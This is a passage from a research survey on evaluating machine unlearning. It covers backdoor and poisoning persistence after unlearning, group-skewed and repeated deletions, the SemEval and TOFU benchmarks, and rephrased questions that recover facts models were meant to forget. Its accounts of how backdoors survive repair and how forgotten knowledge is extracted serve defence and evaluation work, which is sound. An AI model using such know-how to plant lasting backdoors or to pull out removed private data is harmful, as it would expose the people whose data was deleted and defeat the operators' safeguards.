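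The third attack does no harm and serves as a test for leftover traces. The experimenters add random noise ξ to some training images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take the clean version of each image and compute g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. They then calculate

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ · ‖g‖)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages zero over many images. A higher average means that the model still depends on noise it should have forgotten. Most of the methods had looked successful under a standard membership inference attack, but this test found traces after all of them. It needs one training run, while U-LiRA needs many models.

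The first of two explanations for these failures from Pawelczyk and colleagues is that poison moves the model much further than the same amount of clean data does, so a method with limited compute can't move it all the way back. They confirmed the larger shift in a simple classifier trained on a network's features. This result fits the theory that unlearning takes longer when the original and retrained models are far apart.

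The second explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the updates that clean data produces, so training on the retain set would barely reverse the shift, however long it continued. The evidence for this comes from linear regression. The explanation can't hold equally for every attack, since fine-tuning on clean data repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate attacks, but it would help explain why backdoors survive repair.

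In all these tests, the operator knows which images are poisoned, so the retain set is clean and a model retrained on it is the right target for unlearning.

### Poison that the operator has only partly found

An operator who checks a random sample of a large dataset will find only some of the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. Their forget set was a random fraction α of the manipulated images, and the rest stayed in the retain set. They measured success by accuracy against the true labels on the affected kind of test image, such as images with the patch.

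In one backdoor test, researchers put a small white patch on 1% of the training images (500 images on CIFAR-10) and relabelled them all as class 0. Retraining without the identified images did not help until they had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. If an operator finds 350 of the 500, for example, the other 150 make up only about 0.3% of the retain set, but a new model trained on that set still learns the backdoor.

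A model retrained on the retain set is therefore the wrong target. A method could match it on every measure and leave the backdoor working. The method should instead be compared with a model trained without any of the manipulated data, which an experimenter who planted the poison can produce but an operator can't. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about the target. The repair phases of the competition's leading entries train on the retain set, so they would reinforce any backdoor hidden there.

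One method, the weight-shrinking SSD, did better than retraining. It removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned data, or 50 images in CIFAR-10. But it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by nine points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100.

SSD failed completely in Goel and colleagues' other test, which swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They traced the difference to how the network stores the two kinds of manipulation. With the backdoor, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set, while with the swapped labels no weight reached 200 times. SSD can shrink the few weights that link a patch to a label, but the confusion from swapped labels is spread across the network, so there is no small set of weights to shrink.

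Retraining also behaved differently on the swapped labels, improving steadily as α rose. So even within corrective unlearning, the ranking of methods depends on how the data was manipulated. The number of classes also matters. SCRUB removed the backdoor from a two-class medical image classifier when much of the poison was still unidentified, because moving the model away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

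Tuning is hard when the operator has neither a suitable retrained model nor the correct labels. Goel and colleagues chose settings by averaging accuracy on validation images and the share of identified bad images whose predicted label changed. This rule suits corrupted labels but would be a poor guide for forgetting ordinary photographs, whose predicted labels should mostly stay the same.

SSD's three inventors, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, later reported a version less sensitive to outliers in *Potion* (2024). It cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, again with only part of the poisoned data known. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Its tests include Witches' Brew, the targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

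### Deletions concentrated in one group

Nobody wants poisoned data in the model. But when many members of one demographic group ask for their data to be deleted, that data is good, and removing it can harm members of the group who didn't ask for deletion.

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite earlier research in which wealthier and more educated people were more likely to request deletion. To see the effect of uneven requests, they tested an extreme case in which every request came from one group and covered half of that group's training images. They measured accuracy on test images of the same group. The groups, one per dataset, were people aged 20 to 29 labelled African American in FairFace, where the model predicts age; blond men in the celebrity image dataset CelebA, where it recognises blond hair; and waterbirds on land backgrounds in Waterbirds.

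| Model | FairFace | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 40.6% | 56.6% |
| Retrained | 58.7% | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Retrained with reweighting | 69.6% | 41.3% | 51.6% |
| L1-Sparse | 69.4% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| SalUn | 60.3% | 30.6% | 39.3% |
| SCRUB | 61.3% | 35.9% | 41.7% |

Retraining lowered accuracy on the FairFace group by 12.5 points, but accuracy on all test images fell by only 0.7. On CelebA, overall accuracy didn't change. An evaluation that reported only overall test accuracy would have missed the harm to the group. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the approximate unlearning methods SalUn and L1-Sparse harmed the group more than retraining did.

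Accuracy falls most for small groups when their data is removed. In another CelebA test, blond men went from 0.8% of the training data to 0.1%, and accuracy on them fell by about 20 points. Cutting the share of women without blond hair from 44% to 7% had only a mild effect, since thousands of their pictures remained.

De Min and colleagues' remedy is to retrain with the remaining members of the group counted more heavily. Each image of group g gets a weight proportional to

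(group g's share of the original training data) / (group g's share of the retain set)

If half of a small group's images are removed, each remaining image is given about twice as much weight. This reweighting restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on FairFace and all of it on CelebA, but it helped less on Waterbirds, where the group had fewer than 60 training images. De Min and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted the few that were left.

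Neither retrained model has seen the deleted images, but their forget accuracies differ. On FairFace, the model retrained in the ordinary way classified 57.8% of the forget set correctly, and the model retrained with reweighting classified 69.3%. The reweighted model is better at recognising people from that group, including those it never trained on. An unlearned model with a forget accuracy of 69% would therefore be about 11 points too high compared with the first model, but almost exactly right compared with the second.

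De Min and colleagues use the reweighted model as their standard. That is sensible for an operator who must keep serving the group, but meeting this standard takes more than removing the data's influence. Ordinary retraining is still the right comparison for the narrower question of what the original training procedure would have produced without the deleted data. The two aims can also be hard to tell apart in the results. L1-Sparse kept the FairFace group's accuracy at 69.4%, but its forget accuracy was 74.1%, above both retrained models, so it may have protected the group partly by forgetting too little.

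The same paper also proposes an approximate method, MIU, which weakens the link between a model's features and group membership during unlearning. With reweighting, MIU reached 70.3% on the FairFace group, 41.3% on CelebA and 53.7% on Waterbirds. Both remedies need group labels, which many operators don't have and may not want to collect. The differences between methods shrank when the deletions came from several groups at once, because the retain set then resembled the original data more closely.

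*Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) had already compared random, minority-only and majority-only deletions on three datasets, with groups defined by race. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced SISA in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They suggested putting the data of people who are likely to request deletion into a few shards, so that fewer models need retraining, but warned that this might make predictions less fair. By contrast, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) reports that a SISA sharding strategy improved fairness under uneven deletions without a significant loss of performance.

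People may also coordinate their requests. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their books from a language model. To study the worst case, they imagine requesters who want to damage the model as much as possible. The most damaging set of deletions is too hard to compute in general, so they approximate it with Shapley values, which estimate how much each example contributes to a model's performance. In image-classification experiments, deleting examples chosen this way clearly did more damage than deleting random ones. Better unlearning can't prevent this, because a model retrained on the same retain set would also lose accuracy.

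An operator may instead want to remove the influence of a whole subpopulation, such as a kind of text that the model should no longer reflect. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) argues that a subpopulation's statistical imprint can persist after its samples are deleted. It proposes deleting samples until the dataset is far enough from the unwanted distribution and close enough to the wanted one. Choosing the most distinctive samples required up to 72% fewer deletions than choosing at random. The model is then retrained on the remaining data, so the problem is choosing which data to remove first. This method can't satisfy a personal erasure request because it deliberately leaves many of the unwanted samples in place. It also needs samples labelled by subpopulation, a limitation that *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) acknowledges.

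### Requests that keep arriving

When a company runs its unlearning method repeatedly, any damage or leftover trace from one run carries over to the next.

Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, tested repeated unlearning requests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They first tuned each method over 100 trials for validation accuracy and resistance to a membership inference attack. In each round they removed a new random 1% of the training data, using the same sequence of forget sets for every method.

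A method called BadTeach soon reduced the model to random guessing, while the others maintained or improved its test accuracy. BadTeach trains the model to imitate a random, untrained network on the forget set and to imitate the model it started from on the retain set. In later rounds, that starting model is presumably the damaged output of the previous round, so the method would carry over old errors while adding new ones. The improvements under other methods may have occurred because several of them continue training the original model, which had trained for only 30 passes.

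Grimes and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tracked only test accuracy, so a method that stayed accurate might still have forgotten less with each request. They also used random samples as forget sets, which are the easiest kind to make up for with the remaining data. In earlier work, they found only one unlearning paper that measured accuracy over repeated requests, and none that did so for images.

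Small losses can add up over repeated rounds of unlearning. If a model starts at 93% accuracy and keeps 99% of its accuracy each time, it falls to about 86% after eight rounds, roughly a year of requests on California's 45-day schedule. Each round lowers accuracy by less than one point, so an operator who compared each model only with the one before might not notice. The operator should instead compare each model with one retrained on all the data that remains after every request so far.

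Leftover traces can also build up, but not always without limit. Suppose each request moves the ideal model one unit further in the same direction, and the operator responds with one training pass that halves the distance to it. The remaining distance is 0.5 after the first request, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it never exceeds 1. The error levels off because each pass also corrects part of the error left by earlier passes. If a method only estimates the effect of the latest deletion and doesn't correct old errors, the total error can grow to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on.

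Certified removal, a family of methods with a mathematical guarantee, tracks the approximation error that builds up over deletions and retrains from scratch when it passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and each deletion adds 0.1, the operator must retrain at the 11th request. A slow-down attack forces earlier retraining by making each deletion add more error. If each deletion adds 0.5, the operator must retrain at the third request. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the attack this way, and *Hard to Forget*, the paper that introduced it, notes that current privacy guarantees put no practical limit on computation.

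Neural networks have no such safeguard, and some competition entries could behave oddly when repeated. For example, a second run of CT would transpose each grid of weights back to its original orientation. Repair changes weights between the two runs, but any it left unchanged would return to their original positions, possibly bringing back information from the first forget set. Grimes and colleagues tested none of the competition entries, so this is only a possibility.

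People may also react to what earlier deletions did to the model. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Alice decides against deleting her data, but after several updates the model starts to repeat her personal information and she changes her mind. They write the request in round t as

u_t = Req(D, θ_0, u_1, θ_1, …, u_{t−1}, θ_{t−1})

where D is the training data, θ_0 is the original model, and each later θ is the model after the corresponding deletion. A requester is nonadaptive if the whole sequence depends only on D and θ_0, and adaptive otherwise. The standard tests are all nonadaptive, because the experimenter fixes the forget sets in advance.

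Even an exact unlearning method can fail when requests are adaptive, meaning that people choose their deletions in response to the models they see. As Cianfarani and Cohen recount, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2021 that SISA's guarantee does not hold for such requests. SISA's models depend partly on how it happened to split the data into shards, so after adaptive deletions the remaining data is no longer independent of that split, whereas full retraining would draw a fresh one. Gupta and colleagues restored the guarantee with differential privacy.

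Alice's experience could result from unlearning that works well. Cianfarani and Cohen also describe an experiment by Carlini and colleagues that removed the examples most exposed to membership inference, after which other examples became more exposed. A company that fulfils one round of removal requests may therefore give other people a reason to make their own.

Retraining on the current retain set is still the right standard for whether a model has forgotten, but it doesn't protect against someone who kept an earlier model's outputs. They may be able to work out whose data the company removed by comparing those outputs with the updated model's. Grimes and colleagues cite research in which these comparisons often revealed more than attacks on a single model, and in which retrained models leaked more than approximately unlearned ones. In their own tests, only some of the unlearning methods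 resisted this attack better than retraining did.

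## Whether the same problem appears in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, where the forget set is a list of images and the target is a model retrained without them. Both are harder to define for language models. Someone may want a model to forget a document, such as a short story, or a fact about a person that may appear in many documents. A developer may want it to forget a body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon.

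*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by how precisely they define what the model should forget. TOFU, described below, lists the exact training examples to forget. WMDP supplies texts about hazardous topics, which may not have been in the model's training data. RWKU gives only the names of 200 celebrities. Without a list of examples to leave out, nobody can say what model retraining would produce.

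Even with such a list, retraining usually takes too much computation, because it would mean repeating the model's pretraining on an enormous collection of text. The operator may not have the retain set either. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) replaces the retain set with texts related to the forget set and some general text.

Researchers therefore tend to test unlearning in language models by asking questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep. Thaker and colleagues found that 82% of the 72 unlearning papers they reviewed from 2024 used this design. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers, so much of the evidence here too comes from a few forget sets.

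### The SemEval contest

The closest counterpart to the NeurIPS image competition is a contest that Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. It drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organisers fine-tuned two OLMo language models, with 7 billion and 1 billion weights, until the models had memorised three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Documents to forget | Documents to keep |
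|---|---|---|
| Short stories written by a language model | 199 | 194 |
| Invented biographies with phone numbers, addresses and other private details | 203 | 202 |
| Real biographies from Wikipedia | 295 | 294 |

The organisers used generated stories because facts from a real book also turn up elsewhere. A model can learn about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, for example, without being trained on the novels. Using generated stories makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out one of the main difficulties of a real copyright request.

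Teams developed their methods on public documents and submitted code, which the organisers ran on private documents of the same three kinds. Each model had to continue documents from a point in their second half and answer questions about them. Forgetting and keeping were scored separately on both tests for each kind of text, giving 12 scores. The organisers combined these with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

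The final score was the plain average of that mean, a membership score, and accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The membership score was

1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

where AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random forgotten biography as more familiar to the model than a random one it never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack is guessing and earns full marks. The organisers disqualified any entry that cut the larger model's MMLU accuracy by more than a quarter, to stop teams from winning by wrecking the model.

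AILS-NTUA, a team from the National Technical University of Athens, won on both models. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The method splits the forget set into chunks and mixes each with a larger sample of retain documents. Training then raises the loss on the forget documents and lowers it on the retain documents.

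| Team, larger model | Membership | Forgetting and keeping | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.048 | 0.944 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.139 | 0.834 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

The membership score decided the contest, since both runners-up did better than the winner at forgetting and keeping. ZJUKLAB's membership score of 0.048 could come from an AUC of 0.976 or 0.024. An AUC of 0.976 would mean that the forgotten biographies still look like text the model was trained on. An AUC of 0.024 would mean that they look much less familiar than text it never saw, which also makes them easy to identify. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the result as a sign of incomplete removal, but the score can't distinguish the two cases. The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that membership scores and measures of word overlap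 are not enough to judge unlearning.

The target for forgotten text is also doubtful. The organisers gave full marks when a model's continuation shared no words with the original, but a model that had never seen the document would share some by chance. In the TOFU experiments, a Llama-2 model that had never read about the authors it was asked about still scored 0.364 for overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. ZJUKLAB's model scored about 0.01 to 0.02 on the documents it had to forget. The tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an overlap that close to zero probably means the model forgot too much.

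The winner's results also varied with the kind of text. When its larger model had to continue documents it was supposed to keep, it scored 0.995 on the invented biographies, 0.556 on the Wikipedia biographies and 0.493 on the stories. An operator who had tested the method only on private details would not have seen how much it damaged the model's performance on the stories.

Running each entry on two models gives some evidence about whether methods transfer between models. Three teams finished in the top five on both. A fourth team, SHA256, came second on the smaller model, but on the larger one its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.275 and the organisers disqualified it. Its final score there, 0.711, would otherwise have beaten the winner's. This damage could not have shown up on the smaller model, whose MMLU accuracy was close to chance before any unlearning.

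AILS-NTUA's two wins are better evidence than one would be. But both models belong to the same family and had memorised the same documents, and each forget set was about half of those documents. The contest didn't test how the method would handle a request to forget far fewer documents, or a topic that isn't defined by a list of documents.

### How TOFU chooses what to forget

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU around 200 fictional authors. The researchers gave GPT-4 a birthplace, a genre, the parents' professions and other attributes for each author, and had it write 20 question-answer pairs about each one. After fine-tuning on all 4,000 pairs, a language model can answer most of the questions. The task is then to make it forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

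The benchmark fixes these forget sets in advance and defines them by the number of authors. One procedure produced all 200 authors, and each has the same number of questions, so any 20 should be much like any other 20. This makes TOFU similar to random forgetting, except that it selects whole people instead of single examples. The NeurIPS competition also removed everything about a few people, but nearly all of its forget set came from one age group.

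Real requests would be less uniform. One author might appear in a single article and another in thousands, and two might be married or have written a book together. TOFU doesn't vary these things. Maini and colleagues also point out that it covers only removing everything about a person, not removing one fact and keeping the rest.

TOFU does have a usable retrained model. The invented facts enter only during fine-tuning, so an experimenter can fine-tune the same pretrained model again without the forgotten authors, at little cost. To compare it with an unlearned model, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question about those authors:

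truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures D, the largest difference between the two models in the share of questions with a truth ratio below any given value. The p-value of this test is the forget quality, and a value near 1 means that the test detected almost no difference.

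A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the difference. With n questions and a small p-value,

p ≈ 2 · e^(−n · D²)

so a D of 0.125 gives a forget quality of about 0.004 with the 400 questions about 20 authors. With the 40 questions about two authors, the exact test gives the same D a forget quality of 0.919.

This matters when researchers compare forget sets of different sizes. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests six methods on all three sizes. ICUL and SPUL add material to the model's input without changing its weights. NPO and RMU change the weights, NPO by training the model away from its old answers and RMU by disrupting the model's internal representation of the forgotten text. The table gives their forget quality and the value of D that it implies.

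| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Implied D | Forget quality, 20 authors | Implied D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.13 | 0.942 | 0.04 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.15 | 0.581 | 0.06 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

Forget quality fell for ICUL and SPUL as the forget set grew, but this is no evidence that the two methods got worse, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that they collapse. The implied difference from the retrained model shrank for both methods. Some of that shrinkage is due to less sampling noise, so they may not have improved either. At both forget set sizes, they were further from the retrained model than NPO and RMU were.

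### When forgotten and retained knowledge overlap

Each question in TOFU is about one author, whose data is entirely in either the forget set or the retain set. A method can therefore do well by detecting whether a question is about a forgotten author. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or answer. The filter refused at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and no other questions, although the underlying model had not unlearned anything.

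To make recognition harder, they joined two questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In their example, a retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both, while ECO, which uses a classifier to spot such questions, answered both correctly. Across the benchmark, the refusing model and ECO did much worse on retained questions when these were paired with forgotten ones. Pairing hardly affected the score of gradient ascent, usually one of the weakest methods, but that score was lower to begin with.

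They made a similar change to the general-knowledge questions that accompany WMDP, keeping the correct answer but replacing one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts the model had to forget. The original model generally did slightly better after the change, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by about 28 points, almost to the level of guessing. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail whenever certain words appeared.

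*SEPS* (2025) follows up on the paired questions and reports that methods trained to say "I don't know" often work on a single question but mishandle the next one. It proposes training on prompts that mix questions the model should answer with questions it shouldn't. This should help with mixed prompts, but it also fits the method to another form of test.

These experiments all change the questions but not the forget set. They bear on the choice of forget set indirectly, because they suggest that methods succeed partly thanks to a clear boundary between what to forget and what to keep. Many real requests have no such boundary. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that, among the knowledge a model was supposed to keep, the largest losses came on the questions closest in meaning to the forgotten topic. Even the best method lost between 2.7% and 9.4% on those questions. Maini and colleagues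 saw the same gradient in one TOFU run, where performance fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. These results fit the idea of entanglement, although closeness in meaning doesn't measure overlap inside the model.

### Smaller forget sets and linked facts

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) does change the forget set, by applying RMU and NPO to random subsets of the forget data in WMDP and in MUSE, a benchmark of books and news articles. On WMDP, random subsets worked as well as the full set, both at removing the targeted knowledge and at preserving the rest of the model's knowledge. The paper reports the same effect on MUSE.

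This is good news for someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability, because nobody can collect every text on a topic. It is less reassuring for a publisher who wants 100 particular articles removed. If a method gets the same score after using only some of the articles, the score probably reflects a general loss of ability on the topic, and is weak evidence about whether the model retains anything from a particular article. The experiments also don't show whether the choice of forget set matters, because a random part of a collection resembles the whole, so the methods were never tested on a different kind of request.

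Facts that depend on each other pose a different problem. For example, a model made to forget which city Ana lives in can work out the answer if it retains the facts that she walks to work and that her office is in Lyon. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with facts from real encyclopaedic data and found that related knowledge could make unlearning much less effective, even when the target fact seemed to be gone. Related facts that the model stored with low confidence also helped it recover the answer.

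Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard. If the facts about Ana's office and her walk stay in the retain set, a retrained model might draw the same conclusion, and an unlearned model that does so is behaving correctly by the usual definition. Ana would still have reason to complain. To protect her, the operator would have to add the supporting facts to the forget set, and the model would lose more of its knowledge. TOFU largely avoids this choice because its fictional authors are unconnected to one another.

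Repeated forgetting requests are the only scenario covered here with encouraging results. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used a method called JensUn++ to remove four topics one after another. After the fourth removal, the model still answered none of the test questions about the first three. This is a demanding test because further training often brings back forgotten knowledge, but four topics is a short series.

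### Asking the same questions differently

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether high benchmark scores hold when the questions are reworded. They published the paper in August 2026 and summarised it in a Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026). They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on TOFU, then made it forget two authors. A second language model reworded the 40 questions about those authors in eight general styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

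| Model | Forget quality | Responses judged to reveal the fact |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Untreated | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. By the benchmark's own measure, three of the four methods were almost indistinguishable from retraining, yet their models revealed nearly as many facts as a model that had forgotten nothing. Even fairly direct requests succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, while multiple-choice versions worked least well, at 45% to 70%. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) had already warned that multiple-choice tests may not show what a model writes when it answers freely.

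Interpreting these rates requires knowing how often a model that never saw these authors would be judged to reveal the facts, which the study doesn't report. That rate would not be zero. In the paper's main example, a model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. The judge also makes mistakes. It gave a high leakage score to a response that said the same author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises a related concern that tests of this kind often give the model information that then can't be distinguished from what it already knew.

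Guessing can't explain every recovered answer, since one NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's parents had shaped his style. The true rate of recovery is therefore probably lower than the table suggests but well above zero. The rate may also depend on the methods and how they were trained. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, unfamiliar kinds of adversarial question raised the share of forgotten knowledge that models revealed by only 0 to 2 percentage points, for every method and model tested. When Gupta and colleagues simply translated their questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, although their measure, based on matching words, was cruder.

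The study rewords the questions but keeps the forget set the same, so every question concerns the same two invented authors. Its results therefore support a related but different conclusion from the image experiments. A method that passes a benchmark's own questions may fail on other questions about the same facts. The results don't show whether it would also fail when the task is to forget a celebrity, a set of linked facts or half of what a model knows about one person.

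## What an evaluation with wider coverage would need

Li and colleagues call for tests on a broader range of scenarios. In their own experiments, the results of Boundary-S, a method that shifts the boundaries between classes, depended heavily on which images were removed. When they removed 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the model still classified all of them correctly, about 10 percentage points above a retrained model. When they removed 1,000 images of one class, the model classified only 22.5% of them correctly, about 71 points below a retrained model. Both tests used the same dataset, network and settings.

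An evaluation could catch such reversals by running every method on every combination of forget set, dataset and network.

### Choosing the forget sets

The six kinds of scenario described at the start could each supply three forget sets.

| Scenario | Three forget sets | A failure they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random forgetting | 0.5%, 2% and 10% of the data | The method hardly changes the model, or damages it in general |
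| Class-wise forgetting | A class with close relatives, a class without any, a group of related classes | The last layer suppresses the class but the features keep it |
| Partial-class forgetting | 10%, 50% and 90% of one class | The model gets worse at the rest of the class |
| Chosen by memorisation | Low, medium and high scores | The method erases too much from ordinary images or too little from unusual ones |
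| Structured forgetting | Everything from a few people, half of a small group, a backdoor attack | The model gets worse for people who stayed, or keeps the backdoor |
| Repeated requests | Eight rounds of random images, of images from one group, and of mixed requests | Damage or leftover traces build up |

The benchmark by Li and colleagues covers parts of the first five rows, but has no forget sets defined by person or group and no repeated requests. It varies the size of some forget sets. The L-CODEC method kept the model accurate when the researchers removed a few images of one class, but accuracy fell sharply as they removed more images, up to 10,000, from all classes.

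Using three forget sets per scenario is a compromise. If the sets differ in size, evaluators can't separate the effect of size from chance differences in which examples were drawn. Chance matters most for small forget sets, so it would be better to draw several small sets of the same size.

Testing structured forgetting also requires datasets that record where each item came from, such as the competition's face dataset or FEMNIST. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that comparisons involving repeated requests must state what each request contains, the order of the requests, how much they overlap and how long the test runs.

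Some recent work provides part of this coverage. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* compares random, class-wise and adversarial deletion on four datasets over five runs, but always removes 10% of the data. *When unlearning is free* (2025) covers the removal of single examples, classes and subclasses on four image and text datasets. The vision-transformer benchmark by Zhao and colleagues uses four datasets and tests both single and repeated unlearning requests, but its main forget sets are all chosen from memorisation rankings.

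### What each cell should report

Each forgetting scenario needs its own models retrained without the forget set, because the right accuracy on that set depends on which examples it contains. The evaluation should also test the unchanged original model and plain fine-tuning in every scenario, since a new method that can't beat both is of little use there.

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on images similar to the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* describes a test that removed half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. Influence Unlearning had the second-smallest average gap of seven methods, and its overall test accuracy was 71.5%, against 72.1% for retraining. But its accuracy on the couches that stayed in the training data was 74.6%, against 99.7% for the retrained model, and its accuracy on couches in the test set was 32.0%, against 49.6%. Each cell should report accuracy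 on the retained and test images most similar to the forget set.

The privacy test also has to suit the scenario. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* leaves out class-wise forgetting because an attack could distinguish a removed class from other images without even using the model. The competition avoids this problem by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones image by image. When only some of the poisoned data has been found, the unlearned model should be compared with a model trained on none of the poisoned data.

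### Equal tuning and hidden scenarios

Tuning can change which method wins, so every method needs the same tuning budget. An unlearning evaluation could follow the example of AlgoPerf, a competition for algorithms that train neural networks faster. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its two sets of tuning rules. Under the first, each team supplies a single range of hyperparameters for all tasks, and the organisers try five combinations from it on each task. They repeat this five times and take the median result. Under the second, an entry has to tune itself, and the time this takes counts against it.

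The tuning budget has to be public in advance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the original AlgoPerf proposal, reports that successful algorithms need a range of settings suited to the number of trials.

AlgoPerf can pick the best of five trials by how soon each reaches a known target, but in unlearning the target is the retrained model, which an operator doesn't have. Each entry would need its own rule for choosing a trial, using only the original model, the forget and retain sets, and validation data. For example, the method in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* takes one gradient-ascent step on the forget set, finds which retained images lose the most accuracy, and uses them to decide how many neighbours to train on.

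Some scenarios should also stay hidden from developers. The NeurIPS competition's final forget set contained different people but tested the same kind of request. AlgoPerf's 2024 competition had hidden variants of its tasks. Passing a variant added nothing to an entry's score, but an entry that failed one lost its score on the matching main task. Five of the 11 algorithms under the competition's first set of rules lost their scores this way on a task about predicting properties of molecules.

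Applied to unlearning, the same rule might void a method's score for random forgetting if the method failed when one group made most of the requests. Developers would still need to know what the removal is meant to achieve, because a method built to match retraining shouldn't lose points for keeping a backdoor that the retrained model also has. A hidden scenario stays secret for only one contest, so organisers would also need a way to generate new ones.

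### The cost of the retrained models

At the competition's 512 retrained models per forget set, six scenarios with three forget sets each on two datasets need

6 × 3 × 2 × 512 = 18,432 retrained models

Adding a second network doubles this to 36,864. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) report in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that training a ResNet-18 on small images took about 1,000 seconds on average. At that speed, 18,432 models would take about 5,100 GPU-hours, or nearly four weeks on eight GPUs, which is feasible for a large laboratory. AlgoPerf's organisers used about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, which is more than 70 times as many GPU-hours. The unlearning grid would take much more compute with large transformers or ImageNet.

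The original models add less, because the same 512 can be used for every forget set on a dataset. Only the poisoned data needs separate original models, since those must be trained on the tampered images.

Running the unlearning methods may take more computation in total than retraining. Testing ten methods 512 times in each of the 36 cells requires 184,320 runs. If each run takes a fifth as long as retraining, roughly the competition's limit, the runs use as much computation as training 36,864 models, before any tuning.

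For repeated requests, the figure of 18,432 is based on comparing with retraining only after the last of eight rounds. Comparing after every round would require another 21,504 retrained models, and comparing after only the first and last rounds would require another 3,072.

An evaluation could avoid most of this computation by working in two stages. The first would use ten retrained models per cell, or 360 in all, which would take about 100 GPU-hours. This is enough to detect errors of 10 points or more, such as those of FCS and CT in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Only methods that passed would go on to the comparison with 512 models, which can reveal differences in confidence on single images.

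### Cheaper scoring and its risks

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared four ways to estimate forgetting quality, F. The most reliable, which they call Full, trains new sets of original and retrained models for every estimate. Reuse-N-N trains one set of each and reruns only the unlearning method. Reuse-N-1 also starts every unlearning run from the same original model. Bootstrapping trains a pool of original, unlearned and retrained models and draws from it repeatedly, so the same model can appear in several estimates.

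The table shows what each procedure needs for one forget set and one method, with 20 estimates of F from 1,024 models of each kind.

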